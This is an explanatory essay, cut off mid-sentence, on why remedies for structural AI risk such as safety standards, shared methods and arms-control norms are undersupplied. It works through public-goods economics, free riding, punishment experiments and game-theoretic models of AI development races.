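# Why remedies for structural AI risk are undersupplied, and proposals for supplying them

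## Structural harm from AI and the goods that would reduce it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, and that changes little if any single actor behaves differently. A remedy is anything that lowers this risk, such as knowledge, shared rules, restraint, monitoring or society's capacity to adapt. Supplying a remedy means spending money or giving up an advantage, and much of the benefit goes to people who contributed nothing. In the 1950s, the economist Paul Samuelson set out the theory of goods that everyone consumes together, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Their work predicts that people deciding separately will supply too little of such goods, and the same reasoning applies to companies and states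 deciding whether to pay for safer AI.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the structural perspective because they found the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse too narrow. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, while misuse involves someone using a system for unethical ends. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead attribute a risk to the situation when changing one agent's behaviour would hardly affect the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

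Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise either fully or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions, made under uncertainty, into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on that reading the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so their part in the war was neither an accident nor misuse.

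The other illustration involves AI directly. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash an ordinary accident. But investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent it. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

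The Uber case fits the test imperfectly. If one manager had insisted on leaving the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived, so a single agent could have prevented that death. But the manager could not have changed the pressure on other self-driving teams to make similar trade-offs. The test works for the level of risk across an industry or a period, but works badly for a single event. It also depends on who counts as an agent. A legislature that binds a whole domestic market is arguably one agent, and a different decision there could change the risk a great deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts for domestic remedies. They consider the international problem harder because no comparable authority stands above states.

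Later definitions also rest on a counterfactual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, describes harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The paper adds that no human or AI intends the harm, and that its causes build up slowly enough to leave time, in principle, to counteract them.

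The category still has no clear boundaries, and Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone helped to write, goes further and treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. On that view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post classes the Uber crash as partly an accident because the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter objected that the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe and had prioritized looking good. The author largely agreed, and concluded that when things go wrong, the cause is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

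The objection is right, and it means structural risks can't be neatly counted. It matters less for the question of who pays for remedies, because the answer depends on the remedy. If one company can fix a fault and keep most of the benefit, the usual incentives may be enough, whatever the fault is called. They probably aren't enough if the fix works only when rivals adopt it too, or if it mainly helps outsiders. Shah and colleagues, for example, leave structural risks out of scope because, they say, these often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a sensible boundary for a technical paper, but it leaves these risks for others to address.

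### Three cases and their remedies

Competition can wear down safety margins. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes among its risks a race in which developers or states deploy AI quickly for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The commercial version is easy to follow: a company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The effect is not automatic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all alter the outcome. Those exceptions also suggest the remedies, which include

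- safety standards that bind every competitor;
- liability rules that make carelessness expensive;
- cheaper testing methods, so that caution costs less time;
- agreements among developers about when to hold a model back.

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

A slower process could reduce human influence over society without any system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, the need weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. Each replacement can be reasonable for the firm or ministry that makes it. The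 losses also compound, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. A country that holds back alone risks falling behind those that do not, which is why the one-agent test comes out as structural here. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues discuss fall into four kinds:

- measuring how much influence people still have;
- limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate;
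- strengthening people's own hold on institutions;
- research on keeping a whole society, and not just one AI system, aligned with human interests.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would run this way. The feedback loops in the scenario all reinforce the decline, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks history suggests that people would interpret what was happening, organise and push back, and that the path could branch or reverse. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect the problem to solve itself. Organised opposition is itself a remedy that someone has to supply, and people who stay at home benefit from it as much as those who campaign. It also relies on the leverage of workers and voters, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to erode. Jedlička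 offers the historical analogies mainly as heuristics, and they cannot establish how much of that leverage would survive.

Military systems raise a similar problem, with much less time to correct it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after being attacked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a worry that AI could help a state find another's missiles and submarines by processing surveillance data better. A state that fears losing them has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible this is. The speed of autonomous weapons could also put pressure on states to adopt them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to turn to such weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating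 at machine speed". A crisis might last minutes, but the deployments that make it dangerous take years, so the case still fits the slow build-up in the DeepMind definition.

Remedies for structural harm from AI include arms control, shared early warning, measures that let rivals verify each other's restraint, and norms about which decisions stay with people. One such norm exists in outline. Shah and colleagues report that American and Chinese leaders affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, a working norm needs a common definition of the problem, agreement on what is off limits, technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations, and someone has to fund each of these too.

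### Who can use a remedy, and who can be kept out

How hard a good is to finance depends largely on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as with fuel. It is excludable if its owner can practically keep others from using it, as with a locked building or a paid subscription. Combining these two properties gives four types of goods. The international examples below follow *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions.

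| Type | Rival? | Excludable? | International example | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | Computing time in a full data centre |
| Club good | No | Yes | A satellite network | A testing tool available only under licence |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | Slots at a public testing institute that must accept every developer |
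| Public good | No | No | A stable climate | A published safety method |

A published method is the easiest remedy to classify as a public good. Once a research group publishes a way to detect deception in a model, any number of companies can use it without depleting it, and the group cannot withdraw it. Before publication, the method is a trade secret, so the group can exclude others from using it. Even after publication, applying the method requires chips and skilled staff, which are private goods.

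A secure data centre belongs in more than one row. Its computing capacity is rival when fully used, and its owner decides who can use it. While there is spare capacity, several developers could share its protection as a club. But if the security stops a thief from copying a dangerous model, people far away are safer too, and the owner cannot withhold that benefit from them or charge them for it.

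An international norm is the closest to a pure public good. If states keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, the risk of war falls for every country, including any that refuses to observe the norm. Members could still keep some benefits to themselves, such as monitoring data or technical help, and those would be club goods.

The distant beneficiaries of the data centre's security receive an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Externalities can also be harmful. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system lets users create intimate images of people without their consent, and the victims bear costs that are not included in the price of developing the product. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore spend too little on preventing such harm. Those who benefit from a good may also free ride,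 enjoying what others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Public goods encourage this because people who refuse to pay still benefit. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies, states and research institutions all to be tempted to free ride on AI safety. Their argument is conceptual, drawing on climate, health and nuclear policy, and does not measure the size of the shortfall.

They separate AI safety into three layers, which behave differently.

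- **Technical.** Open-source evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols lose nothing when more people use them. Unlike clean air, though, people have to build and maintain them.
- **Knowledge.** Scientific understanding of AI, and knowledge of how to govern it, gain value as more people take part. The expertise needed to use them remains concentrated in certain institutions and regions. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether this knowledge is a public good in its own right or a means of producing one.
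- **Institutional.** Organisations can copy good governance practices and procedures for responding to incidents without making them less effective. The specialists who put them into practice are scarce, and an hour spent in one agency is an hour lost to another.

In their paper, "AI safety" covers accidents and misuse as well as slower harms to society, so the layers do not correspond exactly to remedies for structural risk. A technique that makes one model more reliable is primarily a remedy for accidents. It also bears on structural risk if it makes caution less burdensome for every competitor or gives a regulator a specific measure to require. Calling AI safety a public good leaves open whether the total, the weakest or the best effort matters most, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that the label could dilute the accountability of leading developers.

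The layers help explain how a tool can be excludable when the safety it produces is not. Take a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company that builds it can keep the code private and use it to find dangerous behaviour before release. If that prevents a harm that would have crossed borders, people everywhere benefit, including competitors who have never seen the tool. The same tool may also show engineers how to make the model more capable, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep it private and its government a strategic one. Secrecy then leaves other developers' models no safer, even though sharing the tool would reduce the risk for everyone, including its owner. The company can earn money from the tool through a licence or a better product, but it cannot charge the people abroad whom a safer model protects, and few of them will ever know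 they benefited.

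## Why each contributor pays too little

Suppose five AI developers would benefit from a shared remedy, such as a published method for catching deception in a model. Every $1 billion spent on it prevents $3 billion of harm, and the developers share this benefit equally, so each gains $0.6 billion. They decide separately whether to pay, cannot bind one another, and benefit no matter who pays. Economists call this a voluntary contribution game.

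A developer that pays $1 billion gets only $0.6 billion of benefit from its own payment, so it loses $0.4 billion by paying. The other developers' choices affect how well off it is, but they don't change this loss.

| Other developers that pay | Net result if it pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.4 billion | $0 |
| Two | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Four | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion |

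Keeping the money is better for a developer in every row. All five developers face the same choice, so nobody pays. If they had all paid, their $5 billion would have prevented $15 billion of harm, and each would have gained $2 billion after costs. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves the group worse off than joint action would. It can arise even when everyone understands the danger and cares about it.

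In general, this problem arises when *a* < 1 < *na*, where *n* is the number of players and *a* is what each gets back from a dollar that any of them contributes. Here *a* is 0.6 and *na* is 3. Developers would pay without prompting if *a* were above 1, and the remedy would cost the group more than it was worth if *na* were below 1.

### How much the group should buy

Real remedies usually have diminishing returns, so there is also a question of when to stop. Samuelson answered it in 1954, in a paper that took up just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*. Since a public good is non-rival, the value of one more unit is the sum of its values to everyone in the group. The group should keep buying until that sum equals the cost of the unit, while a contributor thinking only of itself stops much sooner:

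- best for the group: MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC
- best for contributor *i*: MBᵢ = MC

Suppose that the first dollar spent on a remedy prevents $10 of harm, and that this return falls by $1 with each additional $1 billion spent. Together, the parties who benefit should spend $9 billion, the point at which another dollar would prevent only $1 of harm. But a developer who receives a fifth of the benefit has no reason to raise the total above $5 billion, because each further dollar would prevent less than $5 of harm and so save the developer less than $1. If no one has a larger share, spending stops there, regardless of who paid. Another $4 billion would have prevented a further $12 billion of harm.

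Asking beneficiaries what the remedy is worth to them does not solve this. The blog post *Paul Samuelson* (2017) quotes Samuelson's warning that each person gains by sending "false signals" and pretending to want the good less than they do. A developer that expects its bill to rise with its stated concern about AI risk has a reason to understate that concern.

### Free riding and externalities

The example so far assumes that the developers suffer all the harm themselves, which is rarely realistic. Suppose 95 percent of it falls on the public. Each $1 billion spent still prevents $3 billion of harm, but $2.85 billion of that benefit goes to the public. The five developers get $150 million between them, or $30 million each.

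If the five signed a perfectly enforced contract and acted as a single company, none of them could free ride. But the combined company would still lose $850 million on every billion it spent, so the best contract for its members would commit them to spend nothing. Society would forgo a net gain of $2 billion for every billion not spent.

Free riding happens among parties who would together gain enough to pay for the remedy, so a binding agreement between them can end it. An externality falls on outsiders, so an agreement that leaves them out doesn't address it. With these shares, a developer acting alone would fund a remedy only if each dollar prevented more than $100 of harm. An agreement among developers would lower that threshold to $20, but the remedy is worth buying for society at anything above $1. Industry agreements can therefore help fund remedies that prevent between $20 and $100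 of harm per dollar, but not those that prevent less.

Fixing only the externality doesn't work either. Suppose a law charged the developers for all the harm, in equal shares because nobody could tell who had caused it. Each developer would get back only $0.6 billion from spending $1 billion, as in the original game, so none would pay.

An article from the Dallas Fed credits the economist A. C. Pigou with the standard answer to externalities, which is to tax harmful activities and subsidise helpful ones. Ronald Coase later showed that whether government is needed depends on the case, since the people affected can sometimes strike a bargain themselves. In principle, the public could pay developers $1 billion for a remedy worth $2.85 billion to it. But this bargain fails because the victims free ride too. Millions of them would have to contribute, and each would do better to leave it to the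 rest.

The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh also separates these failures in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Countries free ride on one another's safeguards. Companies profit from more capable systems, while much of the gain from defensive work goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Leigh concludes that innovation tilts towards capability, which would happen even if there were only one country.

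### Group size and the member that pays alone

Some groups supply themselves with public goods without any agreement. Olson explained that one member may gain enough to justify paying the entire cost. If the good is worth V to the group and costs C, a member with a share F of the benefit will pay when F × V is greater than C. In the original example, V is $3 billion and C is $1 billion, so a developer would need more than a third of the benefit, and an equal share is only a fifth.

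If one developer receives 40 percent of the benefit, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose, each billion it spends now brings it $1.2 billion, so it pays alone and nets $0.2 billion. If the other four share the rest equally, each gets $0.45 billion without paying. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and described the uneven result as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

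Even a privileged group spends too little. With the diminishing returns used earlier, the large developer would stop at $7.5 billion, where its last dollar prevents $2.50 of harm but returns only $1 to the developer. The others would add nothing, although a total of $9 billion would be best for the group.

Olson expected larger groups to do worse, because each member's share shrinks until no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. His most telling evidence was that no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary payments, even though citizens have patriotism, a shared culture and an obvious need for law and order.

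Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that larger groups are at a disadvantage only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. In one of their examples, members of a department share computer terminals. A $500 terminal supplies a tenth of what members need in a department of 10 people and a hundredth in a department of 100, so buying one is worthwhile only to someone who values full access at more than $5,000 in the smaller department or $50,000 in the larger one. Larger groups have an advantage with non-rival goods, such as software that everyone can use, because they are more likely to include someone both keen and rich enough to pay. If 1 person in 100 fits that description, the chance of having at least one is about 10 percent in a group of 10 and 60 percent in a group of 100, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain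 to have one.

Remedies for AI risk also differ in this way. A testing method costs the same to develop whether 5 companies use it or 50, so more companies could mean more potential funders. Inspecting every large data centre costs more with each one built, so Olson's pessimism about larger groups applies. Oliver and Marwell also accept that adding members does not help when a good is too expensive for anyone to buy alone.

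### Would the United States or China pay alone?

The two largest powers are the obvious candidates for a privileged role in AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states might act as a privileged group, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also make others safer. They warn that acting alone could encourage racing between the powers and undo some of the benefit.

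Whether a state would gain enough depends on how much the remedy is worth to it. The best available estimate concerns existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone, which is narrower than structural risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a society should pay if it places no value on future generations. A representative person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* so as to maximise

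u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV, where c + x = y.

The function *u* gives the satisfaction from consumption today, V is the value of the person's remaining life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. At the best level of spending, giving up one more dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the lower risk is worth. Jones assumes that

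δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α measures how effective the spending is.

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, it arrives once after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75 percent. An American life is valued at $10 million, the usual figure in US policy and about 180 times annual consumption per person. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives smaller but still very large amounts.

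| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away, not 10 | 10.2% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Each run finds the best share for someone who already knows the true values, but a government must choose one budget without knowing them. The 33.1 percent is therefore not the chance that a government should spend nothing, and the runs with high stakes should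 weigh heavily in its choice.

The United States seems to pass Olson's test for a privileged actor. Jones counts only American lives and incomes, and in the baseline the first dollar of spending brings Americans roughly $3 of benefit. But the model contains no other countries, and the answer depends on what American money could achieve by itself. If eliminating half the removable risk took a year of the whole world's output, about a quarter of which is American, the same equations would put the best level of American spending at only about 2 percent of GDP, close to the point where spending alone stops being worthwhile. China, with about a sixth of world output, would do best to spend nothing if it acted alone, assuming that its people value their lives at the same multiple of consumption. So the United States is plausibly a privileged actor for this risk, while China is a more doubtful one.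 These results depend mostly on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured.

Actual spending is far below these amounts. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and is at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones had been more cautious in slides from August 2025, which said that spending a third of 1 percent, about $100 billion, was easy to justify.

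One reason for the gap is that the model treats a country as a single person, which it is not. Jones calls the calculation selfish because it leaves out future generations, but it still includes the benefit to every living American. An individual American who gave a dollar would receive about one 340-millionth of that $3 benefit, or roughly a millionth of a cent. A country can therefore pass Olson's test when none of its citizens does, and it then needs taxes to act in its own interest.

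### Contributions in the laboratory

In experiments with real money, people start out less selfish than the game assumes. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments in which average contributions started at 40 to 60 percent of what people had. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

In their own experiment, 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each round every player received 20 tokens, and each token paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A player always earned more by keeping the tokens, but if everyone gave everything, each would finish the round with 32 instead of 20. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others were reshuffled after every round. All the students played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version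 with punishment. In that version, players saw what each member had given and could then pay to reduce another's earnings, at a price of one token for a 10 percent cut and 30 tokens for taking everything.

| Average contribution in the final round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 3.2 | 18.2 |

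Someone interested only in money would never punish in the last round, or in a group about to break up, because punishing costs tokens and earns nothing back. Students did it anyway, and punished people more the further their contributions fell below the average. Fehr and Gächter think that many people are willing to give as long as others do. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves, so contributions fall. Punishment lets them reduce the free rider's earnings instead. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it was withdrawn.

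In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less than groups without it. Punishment groups that stayed together were ahead by the fourth round, and those that were reshuffled were ahead by the ninth. By the end, the advantage was about 20 percent for the groups that stayed together and about 10 percent for the reshuffled ones.

Later work makes punishment look less dependable. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But it lowered efficiency, a measure of group earnings on which full cooperation without rewards scores 1 and no cooperation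 scores 0, from 0.71 to 0.63. The effect ranged from a 43 percent gain in some settings to a 44 percent loss in others. In a second set, with new settings and more groups in each, the average loss was smaller and the best gain fell to 29 percent, but the worst loss was again 44 percent. Whether players could chat was the best single predictor of punishment's effect.

AI developers and governments can talk to each other, which is mildly encouraging, but in other ways their position is worse than the students'. Fehr and Gächter's players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while a company can describe ordinary product testing as safety work, leaving its rivals unsure how much it has contributed. The experiments also involved individuals playing for modest sums, and a board that answers to shareholders may behave differently. Still, contributions fell over the ten rounds, which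 is a reason not to judge voluntary safety spending by its first year.

### Who pays to enforce the rules

Punishment can sustain contributions only if somebody is willing to punish, and people can free ride on that too. In the Zurich groups that stayed together, players who were punished for giving less than everything usually gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. That increase returned 1.84 tokens to each member. A player who spent four tokens to take 30 percent of a free rider's earnings would therefore be down 2.16 tokens after the next round, while the two bystanders would each gain 1.84 without spending anything. The punisher would come out ahead if the improvement lasted three rounds, but would do better still if a bystander paid for the punishment instead. In reshuffled groups, most of the benefit went to strangers.

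Economists call this second-order free riding, which means leaving it to others to punish those who don't contribute. It could easily arise among the five developers from the first example. Suppose four have paid, and one of them can force the holdout to pay $1 billion by ending a business partnership, which would cost the enforcer $0.7 billion. The extra contribution is worth $0.6 billion to the enforcer, so it ends up $0.1 billion worse off, while the other three contributors gain $1.8 billion between them. Enforcement is worth it for the four together, but none of them would do it alone. Even if it cost only $0.3 billion, each would prefer that another did it.

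Anger helps people punish low contributors even when doing so costs them money. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game how angry they would feel on meeting someone who had given 2 francs when the rest of the group had given 14 to 18. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale. Staff at companies and ministries get angry too, but their finance departments ask what a reprisal will cost.

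Within a country, taxes pay for inspectors and courts, and no one is excused from paying because a neighbour has paid. But a government that cuts off trade with another over unsafe AI loses that trade, while any improvement in safety also benefits governments that kept trading.

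## How competition penalises the careful

When others free ride, a contributor loses money. Competition can also make it fall behind its rivals. Uber's engineers feared this when they switched off the emergency brake.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful. Being careful costs a developer $1 billion and prevents $2.4 billion of harm that the two would have shared equally. A careful developer therefore spends $1 billion to spare itself $1.2 billion of harm, so it passes Olson's test and will be careful whatever its rival does. Now suppose relative position also matters, and a careful developer loses $0.5 billion of business to a careless rival.

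| Developer | Rival | Developer's net result without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Careless | Careful | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Careful | Careless | $0.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Careless | Careless | $0 | $0 |

Moving $0.5 billion from one developer to the other doesn't by itself change their combined earnings. But it makes carelessness more profitable by $0.3 billion whatever the rival does, so both developers are careless and earn nothing instead of $1.4 billion each. If *a* is again what a developer gets back from each dollar it spends on care, and *k* is the business it loses per dollar to a careless rival, care is now profitable only when *a* > 1 + *k*, whereas before it was profitable whenever *a* > 1.

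### Three games and their remedies

With competition, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does best by being careless although both would prefer that both be careful. If one developer's care achieves less on its own, the game can become a stag hunt, in which each wants to be careful if the other is. It can become chicken, in which each wants the other to be the careful one, if one developer's care achieves more on its own. The table uses the same $1 billion cost and $0.5 billion of lost business.

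| Game | What prevents the harm | Both careful | Careful alone | Careless alone | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each developer's care prevents part of it | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Only joint care prevents it | 1.4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chicken | Either developer's care prevents all of it | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

*One developer's net result, in billions of dollars.*

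Promises don't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains $0.3 billion by breaking a promise to be careful. To solve it, a penalty for carelessness or a subsidy for care has to exceed that amount.

In the stag hunt, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5 percent likely to be careful. If no business were at stake, the threshold would be 42 percent. Inspections that let each side check on the other could make both confident enough to be careful, without any penalty. But if a careless developer could take more than $1.4 billion of a careful rival's business, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would do better by being careless even if it were sure its rival would be careful.

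In Chicken, a developer gains by committing itself to speed early and publicly, because its rival then does best to be careful. If both are careful, the second billion is wasted because it prevents no further harm. The developers need a rule about who takes care and a way to share the cost. If the careless one paid the careful one $1 billion, each would end up with $1.9 billion.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the competition between states for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that the answer can depend on the size of the danger. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability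 and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the danger from racing:

- if λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent joint restraint cannot last;
- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last;
- if λ > (1 − g)α, restraint can last, and unconditional racing cannot.

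With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both held back. But a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less if it slows down while its rival keeps racing than if it races too. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until release builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

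### How much competition adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two reasons for companies to go too fast. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each wants to avoid a catastrophe, finish early and win a commercial prize. The first reason to go too fast is that finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. The second is that each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates for all three.

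| What influences the companies | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither problem: one rule sets the pace for all | 6% |
| Each ignores the danger to the others, but speed wins no prize | 12% |
| Each counts the full danger of its own speed, but speed helps win the prize | 33% |
| Both problems together | 75% |

The two problems multiply each other, since a company that ignores most of the danger will accept more risk for the same prize. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Replacing the 75 percent with 25 lowers competition's average share of the gap between racing and a common rule from 65 percent to 44 percent.

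### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and μ is below *en*, every team chooses

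s = μ/(en).

More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety, while giving capability a larger role increases it. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take no risk, but five teams run a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20 percent.

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. For two teams with the same values of μ and *e*, the risk is 33 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. The risk rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front.

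The finding about public information depends on the rule that the slightest lead wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states choosing between safety and performance in a race where a small lead only improves the odds of winning. In this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. Disclosure might therefore help or harm, depending on how much a small lead in AI improves the odds of winning.

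### When safer technology invites more risk

A better safety method can encourage developers to take risks they had avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose whether to deploy a technology now and, if so, how powerful a version to use. More powerful versions are more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster.

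In one example, a state leads its rival and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys any version yet. If that risk is between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a less powerful version and the laggard holds back. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they can. A safety advance that lowers the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Once both states are deploying the most powerful version they can, further safety advances reduce the danger.

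Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the companies speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. So a shared safety method can still be worth having in a race, but its benefit may be smaller than tests at a fixed pace suggest.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a capable laggard with a bitter rival is especially likely to cut corners. An experiment with people, reported in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives this some support. Paired participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum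 from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to behaviour, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so.

The effect of falling behind was less certain, and was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. Both results came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing. The setback threatened only the player who took the risk, so the experiment tests the pressure to keep up but not the willingness to endanger others.

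### The most reckless competitor

A careful developer sometimes makes nobody safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), *N* players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but if the loosest ones pass an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. A player with stricter restrictions than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without lowering the risk, so it relaxes them. All the players end up with the same restrictions, and how strict these can be depends only on the player that values winning most.

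If the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the safest outcome that can last has a chance of catastrophe of

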